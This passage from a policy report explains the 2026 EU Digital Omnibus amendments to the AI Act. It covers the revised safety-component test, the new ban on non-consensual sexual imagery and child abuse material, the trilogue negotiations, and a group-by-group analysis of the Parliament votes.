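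A second change affects which AI in a product counts as high-risk. The category includes AI that serves as a "safety component". The old definition covered any component whose failure endangers people or property, and any that performs a safety function, which it left undefined. The new definition adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as convenience, performance or quality control does not count.

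Lift software that stops the doors from closing on someone would count as a safety component, but software that sends empty cars to busy floors normally would not, because people merely wait longer if it fails. Parliament had proposed a tighter test, under which the component also had to be necessary for the product to meet EU safety requirements. The negotiators dropped that test and added that an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its provider sells it as a convenience. Without this addition, providers could avoid the rules through how they describe a system's intended purpose, since they decide what that purpose is.

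The final law also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. If a product law lets a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of paying an outside assessor, the manufacturer keeps that choice when it adds high-risk AI. But to use it, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements, so this relief too is unavailable until those exist.

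### The ban on nudifiers

Nudifiers are AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. MEPs debated such deepfakes in plenary on 20 January 2026, two months after the proposal came out. The AI Act already required the disclosure of deepfakes, but disclosure does little to help the people depicted.

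By the end of March, both Parliament and the Council had added a ban on non-consensual sexual imagery to the Act's list of prohibited practices. Parliament's version covered realistic images and videos that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. It exempted companies that had "effective safety measures" against such output and kept them in place after launch. The Council's version also covered audio and added a separate ban on child sexual abuse material. The separate ban was important because Parliament's text protected only identifiable people, so it would not have covered images of invented children.

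The final text includes both of the Council's additions and treats companies that supply AI differently from those that use it. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

1. Making the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

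The safeguards exception applies only to the second case, general image generators that can produce nudity among many other things. An app designed to undress people without their consent is illegal whatever filters its maker adds. In its summary, the European Parliament blurs this distinction by saying that suppliers may not sell these systems "unless they have adequate technical safeguards".

Parliament and the Council had both asked for "effective" safeguards, so the final law's "reasonable and adequate" looks like a concession to providers. The recitals limit that concession. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Providers could filter training data, train the model to refuse, or block certain requests and outputs. A single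 successful workaround would not make a system illegal, but a provider that left a widely known workaround open probably could not rely on the exception.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making banned images. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for advertisements does not break it, even if the tool produces a banned image by accident. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the new rule works mainly by keeping the tools off the market. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, for example, seems to fall outside the ban on use, although criminal law may apply.

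The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish depictions, or edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening a picture. Consent must be explicit and specific to making the image, so permission to take a photograph is not enough. Doctors may use such systems for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent. The ban on child abuse material has an exception that allows work by the police and by people testing a system's safeguards.

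The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The AI Office enforces it for systems like Grok, as negotiators kept the office's central supervision of such systems.

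## The votes, the negotiations and the final law

The Digital Omnibus on AI passed comfortably every time MEPs voted on it, but not always with the same supporters. In March 2026 nearly all members on the right of the chamber voted for Parliament's negotiating position, but in June most of them abstained on the law agreed in trilogue.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March: IMCO and LIBE, negotiating position | 101 | 9 | 8 |
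| 26 March: plenary, negotiating position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June: IMCO and LIBE, trilogue deal | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June: plenary, Patriots' motion to reject the deal | 135 | 468 | 51 |
| 16 June: plenary, trilogue deal | 423 | 57 | 174 |

### From the draft report to the March votes

The two rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of Renew, produced their draft report in February. It contained only the points on which they could agree, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. Several shadow rapporteurs then published their own amendments, so the groups did much of their bargaining between the draft and the committee vote.

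IMCO and LIBE adopted the compromise on 18 March. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, McNamara welcomed it as acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". The vote drew support from well beyond those parties, including from the ECR, though Piotr Müller, the group's Polish shadow rapporteur in IMCO, called the text only a partial step forward. He wanted more realistic timelines and more room for research and business use.

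Müller also regretted that the committees had rejected an ECR amendment that would have required the Commission to keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers, as the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns* reports. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Social Democrat, had asked in January for a record of how the Commission came to reopen the AI Act. Suspicion of the Commission's contacts with large companies evidently extended beyond the left.

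On 26 March the plenary held 29 roll-call votes on amendments before the final vote. It largely confirmed the committees' text, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) records that in the final vote 25 members of The Left voted against and 12 members of Renew, nearly all of them French, abstained. Birgit Sippel, the German Social Democrat who had fought the removal of the registration duty, also abstained, even though the position kept that duty.

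The timetable left little time for outside advice. The European Economic and Social Committee delivered its opinion on 18 March, the day Parliament's committees voted. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, delivered its own on 7 May, the day of the final deal. Both dates appear in Parliament's resolution of 16 June.

### Why the talks failed in April

The negotiators had planned to finish in two political meetings, the first on the day of the plenary vote and the second on 28 April. When the second began, they had already agreed on the fixed dates for the high-risk rules, which were the main purpose of the bill. They stopped without a deal after 12 hours, at about two in the morning.

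The negotiators had failed to agree on Parliament's plan to move AI in products such as toys and medical devices from the AI Act to the products' own safety laws. According to Casovan in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, the Council refused the change and the Commission did not support it either. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reported that the details of the nudifier ban were also in dispute.

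The institutions were divided internally. Foo (2026), in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, reported that some governments and some MEPs had insisted on exempting these industries. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had backed looser rules for industrial AI, and the German manufacturer Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Bracy, in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, also quotes Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association Digital Europe, who welcomed the extra time as a chance to avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. She gives no period or method for that figure in the quoted comments. The Commission had put the cost of the high-risk rules at €200–600 million a year, and even at the top of that range, those costs would take more than fifty years to reach €31 billion.

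In Parliament, Brando Benifei of the S&D warned that moving every sector would split the AI Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" and wanted to explore alternatives with the Council. McNamara, who was supposed to defend Parliament's position, understood the case for reducing overlaps but feared that regulating AI through product laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the work on AI standards at CEN and CENELEC, hoped that the high-risk part of the Act would keep its structure, because changing it would undo some of the groundwork for the standards. Late standards were the reason for the delay, and Parliament's change risked holding them up further.

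In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, Kim van Sparrentak, the group's Dutch negotiator in IMCO, called the breakdown in negotiations "a German EPP coup together with the far right". The Greens said Kokalari had delayed for hours before Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen proposed the two-week pause. Kokalari replied that Parliament had given its negotiators a strong mandate for simplification and that the Council needed to show it was serious about cutting overlaps.

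Kokalari had a point about the mandate. The plenary had adopted the change to product rules as part of its position, and van Sparrentak and her colleague in LIBE, Markéta Gregorová, had both voted for that position as a whole. But the position was a starting point for negotiations, and the Greens were ready to give up this part of it to secure the dates and the nudifier ban.

The talk of a right-wing majority was also realistic. The EPP, ECR, Patriots and ESN had cast 349 of the 637 votes on 26 March, enough to pass a text without centre-left votes. But such a majority could not make law without the Council, and each week of deadlock brought the original high-risk rules closer to applying, so a party that wanted both the delay and the wider exemption for products risked getting neither.

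### The deal of 7 May

The two sides reached agreement in the early hours of 7 May, nine days after the failed session. Parliament settled for an exemption for machinery alone. In July, McNamara (2026) described the talks in *Ireland's digital moment* as "fast and fierce", with late sessions in Strasbourg at which the positions seemed irreconcilable.

The agreement also gave national governments until 2 August 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes. It gave the AI Office its central supervisory role but left national authorities in charge in areas such as law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which carries the Council's announcement of the law, lists both points.

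Civil-society groups urged Parliament and the governments to reject the deal. In the joint statement *EU*, Amnesty International, EDRi and seven other organisations argue that the proposal "should never have been put forward" and that the result encourages industry to use omnibus bills to reopen other protections.

The governments' ambassadors approved the text on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The same day, the Council promised Parliament in writing that it would accept the agreed text if Parliament adopted it, which is the usual way to finish a law at first reading. If the plenary had changed anything in June, the promise would no longer have covered the text, and the two sides would have had less than seven weeks to reach a new agreement before 2 August.

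IMCO and LIBE approved the deal on 2 June. Votes against fell from nine in March to four, while abstentions rose from eight to fifteen.

### The debate of 15 June

The rapporteurs described the law differently to the plenary. Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. McNamara said the omnibus had extended some timelines while preserving the Act's architecture and strengthening protections where possible. The European Parliament's announcement of the vote, *AI Act*, quotes both speeches. Kokalari also said "We have over-regulated Europe", according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026).

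Both descriptions were accurate but incomplete. The law postponed the most demanding rules by up to 16 months but left most of their content unchanged, so a member could vote for it as a first step towards deregulation or to keep deregulation from going further.

Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian who negotiated for the S&D in LIBE, took a position between the two. Fakti.bg quotes him as saying that Europe should develop AI according to its own model, one that combines competitiveness and technological progress with citizens' fundamental rights.

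The other groups complained from opposite directions, as reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*:

- Müller announced that the ECR would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support the development of AI.
- The Patriots and ESN also thought the simplification did not go far enough. So did Renew, McNamara's own group, although most of its members went on to vote in favour.
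- The Greens/EFA and The Left saw no need to have reopened the AI Act at all and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Both welcomed the nudifier ban.

The ECR had tabled amendments to go further. One would have specified that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Another would have tied the high-risk label to a genuine safety function. Pisonero Hernàndez had explained beforehand, in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, that Parliament would vote on these amendments only if the deal failed to win a large majority. The deal won one, so Parliament never voted on them.

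The Patriots went further than the ECR and moved to reject the deal outright. Their motion failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. The group has 85 members, so at least 50 of the votes for rejection came from outside it. Only 57 members then voted against the law, so at least 78 of those who had voted to reject the deal did not vote against the law. Only six Patriots voted against it.

### How the groups voted

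The table compares the European Parliament's roll calls of 26 March and 16 June. Each cell gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Group | 26 March | 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 9–25–3 | 8–31–2 |
| Greens/EFA | 38–7–3 | 35–2–9 |
| S&D | 101–2–3 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew | 57–0–12 | 57–0–11 |
| EPP | 167–0–0 | 167–0–1 |
| ECR | 74–0–0 | 13–0–62 |
| Patriots | 83–0–0 | 20–6–51 |
| ESN | 25–0–2 | 0–0–22 |
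| No group | 15–11–0 | 9–14–5 |

Support fell by 146 votes between the two dates. It fell by 149 among the ECR, Patriots and ESN combined, and by 10 among the Greens, The Left and the members without a group, but rose by 13 in the S&D.

The most likely reason is the change to product rules. In March the right voted for a broad version of the change, but in June the deal covered only machinery. Müller had already thought the March text did not go far enough, so a weaker version was unlikely to satisfy the ECR.

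EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens/EFA supplied 373 of the 423 votes in favour. The Greens' 35 votes were not needed, because the other three groups cast 338, enough to pass the law even if all the other 316 members taking part had voted against it. The law therefore passed with the centrist majority McNamara had spoken of in March, and the right-wing majority that had seemed possible during the April talks did not form.

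Members who thought the law cut too little from the AI Act mostly abstained, with the ECR, Patriots and ESN supplying 135 of the 174 abstentions. Those who thought it cut too much mostly voted against it, and The Left supplied 31 of the 57 votes against. The difference makes sense because the original high-risk rules would have started on 2 August if the law had failed. For a party that wanted fewer rules, that was worse than the deal, so abstaining let it register a complaint without risking the outcome it liked least. The Left objected to reopening the Act at all and preferred the original.

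Most Greens voted for the law, although they called it a surrender to blackmail. In November they had opposed any pause, but by June they had reasons to prefer the deal to its collapse. Rejection would have meant losing the nudifier ban. It would also have produced the "regulatory chaos" that van Sparrentak had warned of in April, with rules in force but no standards to go with them.

The deal was also closer to the Greens/EFA group's views than the position most of its members had supported in March, since medical devices, toys and most other products stayed under the AI Act. In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026), van Sparrentak called the result "a Green win especially for women and children" and said the group had kept deregulation to a minimum. That understates the deregulation, because the law grants the longest delay the Commission had proposed. Still, the group's votes against fell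 from seven to two, and its abstentions rose from three to nine.

French members voted differently from those of the other large countries. Only seven of the 73 who took part voted for the law, and 57 abstained, a third of all the abstentions in the chamber. The Patriots account for part of this, but the French members of Renew and the Socialists also mostly abstained, according to Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*. France's own minister for AI had backed the postponement in November. Most French members of Renew had already abstained in March, so the May compromise cannot explain their reluctance. Three French Socialists who voted for the March position later stated for the record that they had meant to abstain.

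### Adoption by the Council and the months since

The Council adopted the law on 29 June in Luxembourg, at a meeting of ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). The choice of ministers has no significance, since any Council meeting can adopt a text that governments have already agreed. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication, and replaced the original start date for Annex III systems six days before that date.

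McNamara sounded less suspicious of the delay in his July article than in January, when he accused the Commission of copying large technology companies' proposals. He now wrote that a practical problem had driven the bill, namely that the standards would not be ready. He remained wary of the omnibus method, arguing that such bills move fast and that this one came without an impact assessment, so the result "is not always simpler — sometimes it is just weaker". He was looking ahead to the companion bill on data and privacy law, which Parliament still had to settle.

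Criticism also came from people who wanted the AI Act loosened. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems, that the June changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU mainly gave itself more time. This is largely right about Annex III, because the rules that will apply to hiring and credit software in December 2027 are much the same as those due to apply in August 2026. It is less fair to the rest of the law, because the machinery exemption and the narrower definition of a safety component change which rules some manufacturers must follow.

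In a plenary debate on 22 October about what else should govern AI, most speakers favoured international cooperation, including with the United States and China, but disagreed over how far to regulate and how much responsibility to put on developers, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). The Commission also defended withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Some MEPs wanted to revive the proposal. Four days later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a split on the issue among the centrist parties that support the Commission's president.

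Liability matters more while the high-risk rules are on hold, because people harmed in the meantime depend mainly on claims after the event.
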